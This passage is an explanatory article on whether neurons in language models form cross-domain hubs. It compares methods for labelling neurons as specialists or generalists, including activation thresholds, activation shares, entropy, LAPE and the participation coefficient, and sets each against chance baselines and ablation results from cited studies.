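# Whether language model neurons form cross-domain hubs

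## Neurons, domains and what "hub" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The same network handles biology questions, Spanish prose, arithmetic and computer code, and researchers have asked how it divides these jobs among its parts. They examine neurons most closely, and even a small model has more than 200,000. Researchers call neurons that respond to only one kind of material specialists, and those that respond to many kinds generalists, shared neurons or hubs.

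A neuron may respond to text from many fields, but the word "hub" suggests a place where the model also combines information from those fields. Researchers have no agreed definition of a cross-domain hub, and it is an open question whether neurons with broad responses help combine information in this way.

### What a neuron computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the contributions of all earlier components, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. This running sum is called the residual stream.

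A neuron, in the strict sense, is one hidden unit in an MLP block. In its simplest form it multiplies every number in the incoming vector by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant called the bias. A nonlinear function then reshapes the total. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. With x for the incoming vector, w_in for the input weights, b for the bias and w_out for the output vector:

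activation = max(0, w_in · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w_out

The bias can change which texts a neuron responds to. Suppose that one number in x is 1 when the text concerns medicines and 0 otherwise, that another does the same for law, and that a neuron has a weight of 1 on each. With a bias of 0, its activation is 1 for medicines, 1 for law and 2 for a text about both, so it responds to each domain and adds the two responses. If the bias is −1 instead, its activation is 0 for medicines, 0 for law and 1 for both, so it responds only to the combination.

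Many newer models, such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. In one of their illustrations, the gate detects that a verb should come next and the other weights detect "review" as a candidate for the next word, so the neuron strengthens "review" where a verb should come next. The multiplication lets a neuron easily make one signal conditional on another, and it also allows negative activations. But gating is weak evidence of integration, because Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two sets of input weights point in unrelated directions and still seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

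An MLP neuron works on the vector at one token position at a time, while an attention head carries information from one position to another. If a question mentions a drug in its first sentence and a statute in its third, attention heads have to bring information about both to one position before any neuron there can combine them.

Researchers do not always use "neuron" in the strict sense. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the individual numbers in a layer's hidden-state vector, 768 per layer in the small model Pythia-160M. *RACE* (2026), which presents a method for selecting important neurons, includes units in the attention blocks. In one configuration, the method picked the top 1% of units separately for mathematics, code and general text. The three sets had a Jaccard overlap (units in all three sets divided by units in any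 of them) of 0.264 for attention units and 0.085 for MLP neurons, so pooling the two kinds would show more sharing than MLP neurons alone.

### Domains are the researcher's choice

A domain is a category of input or task, and the model does not determine its boundaries. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, applied one measure to two lists of domains in three models. One list contained academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the other contained English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron, they added up its average activity in each domain on a list and calculated what share of that total came from a single domain. None of the 939,008 neurons exceeded 60% for an academic subject, but between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model did for a language or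 for code. The same models therefore appear to have either no specialist neurons or thousands of them, depending on the list. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text, since Chinese and English share few tokens, while biology and physics questions are both written in English with much the same vocabulary.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) defines domains by mental operation. It sorts 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, because neuroscientists associate each with its own network in the human brain. Formal reasoning covers subtraction in symbols ("132 − 129 ="), the same subtraction in words, logic puzzles and Python programs. A neuron that responds to both arithmetic and Python would therefore count as a specialist under this scheme but as a generalist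 under the one in *RACE*, which separates mathematics from code. Han and colleagues note that many of their tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses, so the domain assignments are hypotheses.

Categories can also overlap. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) hypothesises that a multilingual model first forms separate representations for "house", "casa" and "Haus" and later merges them into a single concept of a dwelling. A neuron for that concept would span three languages and one subject. Culture and language are harder to separate, because text about Danish customs is often in Danish. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on average, 56.7% of the neurons that looked specific to a culture still did after the researchers separated out language.

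The format of a text also affects which neurons are identified as domain neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines models that split their MLP layers into many experts and send each token to a few of them. Sets of domain neurons from paired material in different formats overlapped by only about 35% on average. Some of the apparent response to a subject may therefore be a response to the question's format.

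### Three claims under one word

A unit is any component that researchers can measure separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or an expert. When they call a unit a hub, they may mean that it responds to many domains, that it has strong links with many other units, or that it combines information from several domains. Three hypothetical neurons illustrate how much these claims differ.

A neuron that fires at the end of every sentence would be active in biology textbooks, Spanish novels and legal contracts, making it a generalist by any count of domains. But it would only be tracking a punctuation mark. Its activation would correlate with that of very few other neurons, and it would not combine information from biology with information from law.

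A neuron that activates only on Python code can be a hub in the sense of connection, even though it combines nothing across domains, if its activation within that code rises and falls with that of several hundred other neurons. In the architecture, all neurons in an MLP layer have the same links, because each adds its output to the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. Zheng and colleagues instead define a link by the correlation between two units' activations over the tokens of a text. Their hubs are the units with the highest degree, meaning the most or the strongest links.

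The last of the three is a prescription neuron. It fires when a text combines a medicine with a legal rule, as in a question about whether a pharmacist may sell codeine without a prescription, and the model's answer depends on this neuron. It has few links, since only two earlier units drive it and one later unit uses its output. It does not fire on pharmacology alone or case law alone, so a researcher who tested one domain at a time would miss it, although it is the only one of the three that integrates information across domains.

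Each of these neurons has one of the properties and lacks the other two, so none of the properties implies another. A real neuron might well have all three, but each needs its own evidence. The claim about combination is the most demanding. An integrating unit is one whose output depends on a combination of information from different domains and whose output the model then uses.

"Integration" is ambiguous. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that people use the word both for redundancy, where several sources carry the same information, and for synergy, where the information is available only from the sources jointly. A neuron for "dwelling" that responds equally to "house" and "casa" relies on redundancy, since either word is enough to activate it, whereas the prescription neuron needs synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez,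 Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, illustrate synergy with stereoscopic vision, in which depth comes only from the two eyes together. They looked for synergy between pairs of attention heads and between pairs of experts. Synergy between two heads does not show that a single neuron joins pharmacology to law, because both heads may be processing the same subject.

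### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language comes from neuroscience, where researchers used different senses of "hub" to answer different questions. Brain networks consist of modules, groups of regions with dense links among themselves and sparser links to the rest. *A mechanistic model of connector hubs, modularity, and cognition* (Bertolero, Yeo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes local hubs, which have strong links within their own module, from connector hubs, whose links spread over many modules. The participation coefficient measures this spread. Connector hubs were meant to explain how a modular brain integrates information, for example how visual information reaches the motor system. In brain scans of 476 people, Bertolero and colleagues found that the arrangement of hubs and modules predicted performance on four tasks. They acknowledge that researchers had inferred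 what hubs do from their position in the network, and their own evidence is correlational.

In practice, the units whose links spread across modules are not always the ones with the most links. *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* classifies 34 brain regions as connectors between modules, only three of which were also hubs within their own module. The degree measure that Zheng and colleagues use for language models does not distinguish the number of links from their spread, so a unit with a very high degree could be a local hub like the Python neuron. Brain studies of this kind also examine regions that contain millions of cells. The nearest precedent for single neurons is the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring is known. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system* (Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee,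 2018) identifies functionally critical neurons by their links within and between modules.

The multiple-demand network is defined by how its regions respond rather than how they are wired. Brain scans repeatedly showed activity in similar frontal and parietal areas during very different tasks, and the multiple-demand hypothesis tried to explain how a limited set of regions could support goal-driven, intelligent behaviour in general. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used data from 449 people to locate ten core regions in each hemisphere. In the brain, as in a language model, responding to many tasks does not establish that the tasks share a representation. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* raises the possibility that a region serves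 both hearing and sight while its cells represent the two in separate patterns. Oddly, Han and colleagues use this general network as the model for only one of their four domains, formal reasoning.

The semantic hub is a concept from research on memory for meaning. In semantic dementia, a disease that damages the anterior temporal lobes, patients lose their knowledge of a thing in every form at once. They may fail both to name a camel in a picture and to understand the word "camel". The hub-and-spoke model explains this with separate stores for how things look, sound and feel (the spokes) and a region in the anterior temporal lobe that ties them into one concept (the hub). *Model of human cognition* (Wu, 2025) includes a semantic hub as one of the four modules in a theory of the mind. The closest counterpart in a language model would be the merged "house", "casa" and "Haus".

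### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and ablation

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, it might fire on quantities in recipes, the surnames of chess players and closing brackets in Java. A neuron that fires on quantities in recipes, physics problems and company accounts also responds across domains, but to one thing that appears in all of them.

One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features (properties of text it tracks) than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent Welsh place names, tax law and knitting with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A later layer can recover a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by its value in that feature's pattern, adding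 the products and setting negative totals to zero. A Welsh place name alone gives 1 for place names and 0 for the other two features. If tax law appears in the same sentence, both features come out at 0.5, so the scheme suits features that seldom occur together. The first neuron has a nonzero activation for each of the three topics, so it can look like a hub even though it combines none of them.

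Ablation tests whether a model uses a unit. Researchers replace the unit's activation with another value and check how the model's output changes. Armstrong and colleagues set activations to zero. Han and colleagues use the value from a slightly different input. For the sum 86 + 15, they would give a neuron its activation from 86 + 16. If the answer shifted from 101 towards 102, that would show that the model relies on that neuron for the answer. Arora and colleagues use the neuron's average over a dataset. When they did this to all but about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model still chose between singular and plural verbs almost as it had before. They see this as a reply to researchers who consider single neurons too polysemantic to be worth studying. However, the sentences followed simple templates, and a small set of neurons may still include polysemantic ones.

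The choice of replacement value matters most for neurons that respond broadly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 3 on every text. Replacing that activation with its average leaves it at about 3, and the model behaves as before. Replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, so performance may drop in every domain even if the neuron carried no information about any of them.

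## How units are sorted into specialists and generalists

To label a neuron, researchers score its response to each domain, for example by averaging its activation over medical text and over legal text. They then set a threshold and count the domains whose scores pass it. A neuron is a specialist if it passes in one domain and a generalist if it passes in several. Studies make different choices at each step, so the same neuron can get either label.

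Suppose a neuron's mean activations are 0.9 on medicine, 0.5 on law, 0.4 on history and 0.2 on arithmetic. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, it counts as a specialist because only medicine passes, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it a generalist because law and history pass too.

### Scoring the response

A score can measure how often a neuron fires or how strongly. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the fraction of tokens on which the activation exceeds zero. Armstrong and colleagues use the average absolute activation. Suppose the imaginary neuron fires on 30% of tokens in all four domains, but its average activation when it fires is 3 on medicine, 1.67 on law, 1.33 on history and 0.67 on arithmetic. This gives the means of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The neuron then shows a clear preference for medicine when scored by strength, but no preference when scored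 by frequency.

The two studies also measure the activation of gated neurons differently. Tang and colleagues use only the gate's output, whereas Armstrong and colleagues use the product of the gate and the other signal, which is what the neuron passes on. A neuron whose gate is open but whose other signal is near zero therefore counts as firing for Tang and colleagues and as nearly silent for Armstrong and colleagues.

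Researchers must also choose which tokens to include. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, use only the last token of each input, because the model predicts its answer there. But when Armstrong and colleagues tried complete multiple-choice questions in a pilot, the model's final-token representations grouped by the letter of the answer it was about to give rather than by the content of the question. They therefore removed the answer choices and averaged over every token of the question.

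### Activation above zero

The simplest threshold is zero. Wang and colleagues take one question, translate it into several languages, and sort each neuron by its activation at the last token of each version:

all-shared: activation > 0 in every language

partial-shared: activation > 0 in at least two languages, but not in all

specific: activation > 0 in exactly one language

non-activated: activation ≤ 0 in every language

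A neuron with activations of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on one question in four languages would count as all-shared. The rule treats 0.2 and 0.9 as equal.

These labels describe a neuron's behaviour on a single question. In a test of factual knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept the same label across all the questions, and fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive throughout. A claim such as "this neuron is shared by ten languages" therefore needs a rule for combining labels from different questions.

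The labels also depend on how many languages the researchers include. Wang and colleagues increased the number from three to nine and saw the proportion of partial-shared neurons rise, which they interpret as more languages encouraging more sharing. Some of that rise would be expected by chance. If every neuron fired with a probability of 0.3 in each language, independently of the others, 19% of neurons would be partial-shared with three languages and 80% with nine, because a neuron is unlikely to fire in all nine languages, in none of them or in exactly one. Activations on translations of the same question are far from independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but comparisons across different numbers of languages still have to allow for it.

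*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) counts a neuron as active for a language only if its activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language's dataset. Even with this strict rule, the sets of active neurons were large and overlapped across languages, and the researchers used them only as a baseline.

A looser rule, under which one firing anywhere in a domain is enough, would make almost every neuron a generalist. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of tokens and its firings are independent, the probability that it fires at least once in 1,000 tokens is

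1 − 0.995^1000 = 0.993

Suppose a rule labels a neuron a hub if it fires at least once in every domain tested. A neuron that fires at random on 0.5% of tokens has a 93.5% probability of meeting this standard across ten domains with 1,000 tokens each. With only 100 tokens per domain, its probability of firing in any given domain falls to 39%, so the label mostly reflects sample size. Real firings tend to cluster, since a text that mentions codeine once will probably mention it again, and clustering lowers these probabilities. But the rule would still label the randomly firing neuron a hub, although random firing is no evidence that it is one.

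### Fixed thresholds above zero

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, sort the units of Mamba using a higher threshold, which removes weak responses. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that carries a compressed state forward through a text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token changes that state. The units are channels in the first version of Mamba, where each channel has its own gate, and heads in the second, where each head is a group of channels that share a gate.

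Their categories are classes of token: the marker that opens a text, newlines, punctuation, and words next to white space. For each class they average the input to a unit's gate over 30 documents and subtract the unit's average on reference tokens outside the class. They then count the classes in which the difference exceeds 0.5:

silent: no class

specialist: one class

dual specialist: two classes

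generalist: three or four classes

A generalist here is a unit that responds to several kinds of token, which need not correspond to different subjects or languages. The subtraction is still worth copying. A neuron with an activation of 3 on every text would pass a threshold of 0.5 on raw activation in every domain, but after the subtraction it scores zero everywhere and counts as silent.

Jiang and Zhang fixed the threshold before they ran their main experiments. They chose 0.5 because an input of that size puts the gate in its "on" state, with an output of about 0.97. That reason fits the raw input better than the difference between inputs, which is what they compare with the threshold. If a unit's gate input rises from −3 on reference tokens to −2.4 on newlines, the difference is 0.6 and the unit passes the threshold, although its gate is still almost shut.

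They also tested other thresholds. In the largest Mamba-2 model, the number of heads that specialise in the opening marker rose with the threshold, from 154 at 0.3 to 254 at 0.5, 370 at 0.7 and 514 at 1.0. A stricter threshold can produce more specialists because some units that passed in several classes now pass in only one, just as the imaginary neuron changes from a generalist at 0.3 to a specialist at 0.6. At the same four thresholds, there were 1,457, 1,810, 1,886 and 1,843 dual specialists.

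The threshold also affected later conclusions. Jiang and Zhang held one of the model's gates constant in each set of heads and measured how much worse the model predicted the first tokens of a text. The dual specialists' effect was 6.4 times that of the specialists at a threshold of 0.5, and 2.3 times at 1.0. They attributed the difference to the sizes of the sets, because the effect per head was similar.

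Fixed thresholds have another weakness for MLP neurons. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output vector doubles its activations but leaves its contribution to the residual stream unchanged. The imaginary neuron would then have means of 1.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and at a threshold of 0.6 it would count as responding to three domains, although the model behaves as before. A fixed threshold therefore compares neurons fairly only if their activations are on a common scale.

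### Shares of the total

Dividing by the neuron's own total removes this problem, and the share that Armstrong and colleagues calculate does this:

share(d) = mean activation in d / sum of mean activations over all domains

The imaginary neuron's total is 2.0, so its shares are 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Doubling its activations would not change these shares. The largest share is below Armstrong and colleagues' cut-off of 0.60, so the neuron is not a specialist by that measure, although it is one when the threshold is a mean activation of 0.6.

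A neuron reaches a share of 0.60 when its activation in one domain is 1.5 times its activation in all the others combined. A neuron with shares of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 passes even though it responds substantially to two domains, while one with shares of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 fails even though it responds almost four times as strongly to one domain as to any other. A neuron that fails is not necessarily a generalist in the sense of passing a threshold for several domains, since a neuron that barely responds to anything can also have equal shares.

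Armstrong and colleagues leave out the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation across domains, about 459 in the model Mistral-7B. Masking these neurons damages every domain, so including them would make the damage to any one domain look larger than it is. Leaving them out is sensible in a search for specialists, but in a search for hubs it would remove some of the most obvious candidates before any were counted.

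### Entropy over domains

The largest share ignores how the rest of the activation is distributed. Entropy takes all the shares into account:

entropy = −Σ share(d) × log₂ share(d)

It is zero when all the activation falls in one domain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K for K domains, when the activation is equal in all of them. For the imaginary neuron it is

0.518 + 0.500 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.81 bits

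out of a possible 2. A neuron that responded equally to two domains and ignored the others would have an entropy of 1 bit, and one that responded equally to three would have 1.58. By this measure the imaginary neuron is close to having no preference, although it responds more than four times as strongly to medicine as to arithmetic.

Studies of multilingual models often use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced. They measure how often a neuron fires in each language, divide those frequencies by their sum, and calculate the entropy of the result. They also tried using mean activations, but when they switched off the neurons this variant selected for one language, the model got worse in other languages too.

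LAPE ranks all neurons by entropy and keeps the 1% with the lowest values, rather than using a fixed cut-off. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, this gives about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. Tang and colleagues chose the 1%, so it is not evidence that 1% of the neurons in a model are language-specific. Because entropy depends only on proportions, a neuron that fires five times in Spanish and never in any other language would have the lowest possible entropy. To exclude such cases, Tang and colleagues also require the neuron's firing frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they measured, which in this model is 51.5% of tokens.

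A language-specific neuron in this sense may belong to more than one language. Tang and colleagues' neuron counts for seven languages add up to 34,527, an average of about 1.5 languages per neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also notes that the method counts neurons shared by several languages as specific as long as their entropy is low. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also requires one language to be dominant. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and warns that LAPE is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". The firing thresholds in that study were 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B.

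Not every entropy score measures spread across domains. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, sort the experts in mixture-of-experts models, where a component called a router chooses the experts for each token. They calculate entropy within one domain, from the weight p that the router gives to an expert, and combine it with the fraction of inputs in that domain that activate the expert:

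score = (1 − entropy) × activation rate

Low entropy here is meant to show that the router chooses the expert with confidence. If the router chose the same expert with full confidence in every domain, that expert would have the lowest possible entropy in Hu and colleagues' scheme but the highest possible entropy across domains. Their formula also averages the single term −p log p, which is small when p is close to either 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.85 gives 0.14 and a weight of 0.05 gives 0.15, so an expert that the router barely uses can score about the same as one that dominates.

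Hu and colleagues call an expert general when the router uses it about equally across their three domains (sentiment analysis, mathematics and MMLU). The MMLU test covers 57 subjects, so an expert that specialises in it could still respond to subjects as different as law and chemistry.

### The top fraction of each domain

Another approach is to rank all neurons separately for each domain and keep the top few per cent. A neuron that appears in one set is a specialist, and one that appears in several is a generalist. Because the sets are based on rank, a neuron's label depends on how strongly other neurons activate. Suppose the top 10% for medicine starts at an activation of 0.95 and the top 10% for arithmetic starts at 0.15. A neuron with an activation of 0.9 on medicine and 0.2 on arithmetic would be in the arithmetic set but not the medicine set.

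Selecting a top fraction of neurons also returns a full set for every domain, whether or not the domain has any specialists. Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by how far their share of activation in a domain exceeds 1/K, the value for a neuron without a preference, and take the top 2%. In Mistral-7B, this selects 9,175 neurons per domain, including for biomedicine, where no neuron's share reaches 60%. Classifying a neuron as a specialist therefore requires another measure besides its rank, such as the size of its response or the damage from ablating it.

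### The participation coefficient

The participation coefficient, which brain researchers use to measure how far a region's links spread, works for any network. If a node has k links in total and k_m of them lead to module m, then

participation = 1 − Σ (k_m / k)²

The value is 0 when all the links stay in one module, and it approaches 1 when the links spread evenly over many modules. The familiar cut-offs come from Guimerà and Amaral (2005), in *Cartography of complex networks*. A node first has to qualify as a hub by the number of links within its own module, which must be at least 2.5 standard deviations above the module's average. Guimerà and Amaral then divide the hubs into three kinds:

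provincial hub: participation ≤ 0.30

connector hub: 0.30 < participation ≤ 0.75

kinless hub: participation > 0.75

The two cut-offs correspond to simple cases. If a hub has 5/6 of its links in its own module and each remaining link goes to a different module, its participation is about 1 − (5/6)², or roughly 0.30. If only half of its links are in its own module, its participation is about 1 − (1/2)², or 0.75. Guimerà and Amaral argue that a hub above 0.75 no longer clearly belongs to any module. For nodes that are not hubs, they use boundaries of 0.05, 0.62 and 0.80.

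There is some evidence that the spread of a unit's links across modules matters more than the number of links. In *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, Guimerà and Amaral compared the metabolism of twelve organisms. They found that molecules with a few links connecting different modules were more likely to be present across species than molecules with many links inside one module. The exact cut-offs for sorting units have less support. *Revisiting Date and Party Hubs* (2009), which applies the same scheme to protein networks, calls the boundaries "of course arbitrary".

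In their study of the worm *C. elegans*, Pan and colleagues kept the participation cut-offs but lowered the requirement for a hub from 2.5 standard deviations to 0.7. They found 28 provincial hubs and 23 connector hubs among 279 connected neurons, so 18% were hubs. In the networks that Guimerà and Amaral examined, fewer than 2% of nodes reached 2.5.

The formula also works with shares of activation in place of shares of links. For the imaginary neuron it gives

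1 − (0.45² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.685

which lies in the range for connector hubs. But the result says only that the neuron's activation is spread over domains. It contains no information about links, so it cannot show that the neuron connects anything, and the test for a hub (many links within a module) has no counterpart. The labels also clash with those from the share rule. A neuron with a share of 0.60 in one domain and equal shares in three others has a participation of 0.587, so it would be a specialist to Armstrong and colleagues and a connector by the network cut-offs. To fall to 0.30 it would need a largest share of about 0.83.

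### Cut-offs and the number of domains

A given cut-off is easier to reach when there are more domains. With K domains, participation is highest when every share equals 1/K, which gives 1 − K × (1/K)² = 1 − 1/K. With four domains the maximum is 0.75, so no neuron can exceed the cut-off for a kinless hub. *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks* notes that, because of this limit, kinless hubs cannot occur in networks with two or three modules.

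For the share rule, suppose a neuron has activation a in one domain and b in each of the other K − 1 domains. A share of 0.60 means that a / (a + (K − 1)b) = 0.60, so a = 1.5(K − 1)b. With four domains, the neuron has to respond 4.5 times as strongly to one domain as to each of the others.

| Number of domains | Highest participation | Highest entropy | Activation for a 0.60 share, relative to each other domain |
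|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.58 bits | 3 times |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.00 bits | 4.5 times |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.32 bits | 13.5 times |

A study with ten domains will therefore tend to find fewer specialists at 0.60 than a study with four, even in the same model. Splitting a single domain can change a neuron's label. If the imaginary neuron responds equally to ancient and modern history, with a mean of 0.4 on each, treating them as two domains raises the total from 2.0 to 2.4. The share of medicine drops from 0.45 to 0.375, and participation rises from 0.685 to 0.753, which moves the neuron from the connector range to the kinless range. Dividing entropy by log₂ K sets its maximum at 1 for any number of domains, but the result still depends on where the domain boundaries are drawn.

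### What chance produces

Some neurons would land in several domains' sets even if the sets had nothing to do with each other. Suppose each of ten domains selects 10% of the neurons independently. The probability that a neuron falls in exactly n sets is

C(10, n) × 0.1^n × 0.9^(10 − n)

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to choose n domains out of ten. This puts 34.9% of neurons in no set, 38.7% in one, 19.4% in two and 7.0% in three or more. In Mistral-7B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, about 32,200 would look like generalists with three or more domains, and about 178,000 would look like specialists. With twenty domains, the proportion in three or more sets would be 32%.

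Overlaps between sets need a baseline as well. If two sets each contain a random fraction r of the neurons, they share r² of all neurons and together cover 2r − r², so their expected Jaccard overlap is about

r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

The expected overlap between two random sets is 0.053 when each contains 10% of the units, 0.010 at 2% and 0.005 at 1%. For three random sets of 1%, the expected overlap of all three is about 0.00003. *RACE* reports 0.085 for MLP neurons across mathematics, code and general text, which is far above chance.

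Jiang and Zhang used such a baseline to check whether different measures find the same units. They predicted that their specialists for the opening marker would overlap with the top 10% of units on at least three of four other measures, with a Jaccard value above 0.4. The observed values were between 0.07 and 0.15, not much above the chance level of about 0.05. In the largest Mamba-2 model, they also compared two ways to find heads that respond to the opening marker. The 254 specialist heads and the 254 heads with the highest activation had 13 heads in common. The model has 5,120 heads (80 in each of 64 layers), so two random sets of this size would share 12.6 on average. Ablating either set nevertheless affected the model's predictions.

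An overlap can also be lower than chance. The largest overlap among Armstrong and colleagues' language and code sets is 0.0029, compared with about 0.010 for random sets of 2% of neurons. This is partly because they rank neurons by share. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a large share for Spanish has little left for Chinese.

Independent selection is a weak baseline for claims about hubs. Some neurons are more active than others on any text, and if researchers rank neurons by raw activation, these will appear in many sets. The share of neurons in three or more sets will then exceed the 7.0% expected under independent selection, even if no neuron combines domains. Shuffling the domain labels among the texts shows how many specialists would appear by chance, because it keeps each neuron's general level of activity but removes real differences between domains. A study that reports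 both specialists and generalists needs both comparisons.

### A minimum number of domains for a hub

None of these language-model studies sets a minimum number of domains for a hub. The closest is Jiang and Zhang's rule that a generalist responds to at least three of four token classes, though they do not call these units hubs. They give a reason for their threshold of 0.5, but the minimum of three is just what remains after they name the units that respond to one or two classes. Hu and colleagues use the word "hub" for brain cells with unusually large causal influence. The counterpart in their models is a "driver" expert, which they identify by how much the model's output changes when they disturb the routing within one domain.

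Researchers could set the minimum number of domains for a hub by calculating how many neurons would qualify by chance. In the example with ten independent sets of 10%, about 750 of Mistral-7B's neurons would fall in five or more sets, about four in seven or more, and 0.2 on average in eight or more. Keeping the expected number of accidental hubs in the whole model below one would therefore require a minimum of eight domains out of ten. This rule would still admit a neuron that activates at the end of every sentence, if it ranked highly in each domain, but would exclude the prescription neuron, which does not activate on either of its subjects alone.

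## How widely neurons activate across subjects and languages

The simplest evidence that a neuron might be a hub is that it activates in many domains. Armstrong and colleagues counted the domains in which neurons activate, then masked selected neurons, setting their activations to zero, to see in which domains performance fell. They used three models further trained to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters, 250,880 MLP neurons), Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters, 229,376 MLP neurons), and Mistral (7 billion parameters, 458,752 MLP neurons).

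### Academic subjects

The text for academic subjects came from about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. No neuron's share for any subject exceeded the 60% threshold, and in every model at least 99% of neurons had a largest share of 38.8% or less. A neuron with no preference has a 25% share in each subject. A neuron with a 38.8% share in biomedicine, and the rest spread evenly, responds about 1.9 times as strongly to biomedicine as to each of the other subjects.

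The models' internal activity still differs by subject. Armstrong and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on this activity, and it identified the subject more than 85% of the time. Differences in style may have helped, since the elementary science questions came from two collections that weren't used for the other subjects. But a probe can succeed without any specialist neurons, because it combines small differences across many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each average 1.1 on biology questions and 1.0 on law questions, and vary independently from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.5. A guess based on one neuron would be right 54% of the time, and a guess based on the average of all 100 would be right 84% of the time.

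For each subject, Armstrong and colleagues then masked the 2% of neurons with the largest shares for it and compared the effect with that of a random mask of the same size. Accuracy on the targeted subject fell by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 more than under the random mask, depending on the model. On the other subjects it fell by 0.031 to 0.076 more. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, these extra losses are 12 to 18 and 3 to 8 percentage points. The targeted subject lost up to 2.4 times as much as the others, so the masks were weakly selective, although Armstrong and colleagues call the pattern flat. The mask for elementary science lowered accuracy on every subject, which they attribute to a general loss of ability to answer questions.

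Such broad activation is not evidence that a neuron integrates subjects. Each question belonged to a single subject, so the questions did not test whether neurons combine them. A neuron that responds to punctuation, or a polysemantic neuron, could also have nearly equal shares for all four subjects.

Averaging over all tokens can also hide narrow responses. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the 2% of biomedical tokens that name a drug, and a background activation of 0.1 on all other tokens. Its average is 0.198 for biomedicine and 0.1 for each of the other three subjects, so its largest share, for biomedicine, is only 0.40. That is far too low for the neuron to count as a specialist, even though it responds strongly only to drug names. Background activation is likely in all three models because they use gated neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero.

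A set of neurons can be specific to one subject or pattern even when its individual neurons are not. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to name both the subject of a text and the general pattern it described, such as a tipping point. One text described the collapse of an ecosystem. When the tipping-point neurons were set to zero, the model named the wrong pattern but still identified the subject as ecology. It still recognised a critical threshold when the ecology neurons were set to zero, but named the subject as biophysics. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero changed neither answer. Each set contained about 4% of the model's 1.1 million neurons, and the vast majority of those neurons contributed to several patterns or topics.

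A neuron that helps identify tipping points in ecology, politics and cell biology is general across subjects, but it may be responding to a single pattern found in all three. A neuron for quantities similarly responds to both recipes and company accounts.

But the evidence is weak. Nordfors does not say how he selected the neurons, and he wrote the test texts and chose which cases to show. He gives no success rates, and acknowledges that silencing a pattern's neurons left the subject intact less often. In the ecosystem example, the altered model also described the text as nonsense, so the damage probably went beyond one pattern.

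### Languages and code

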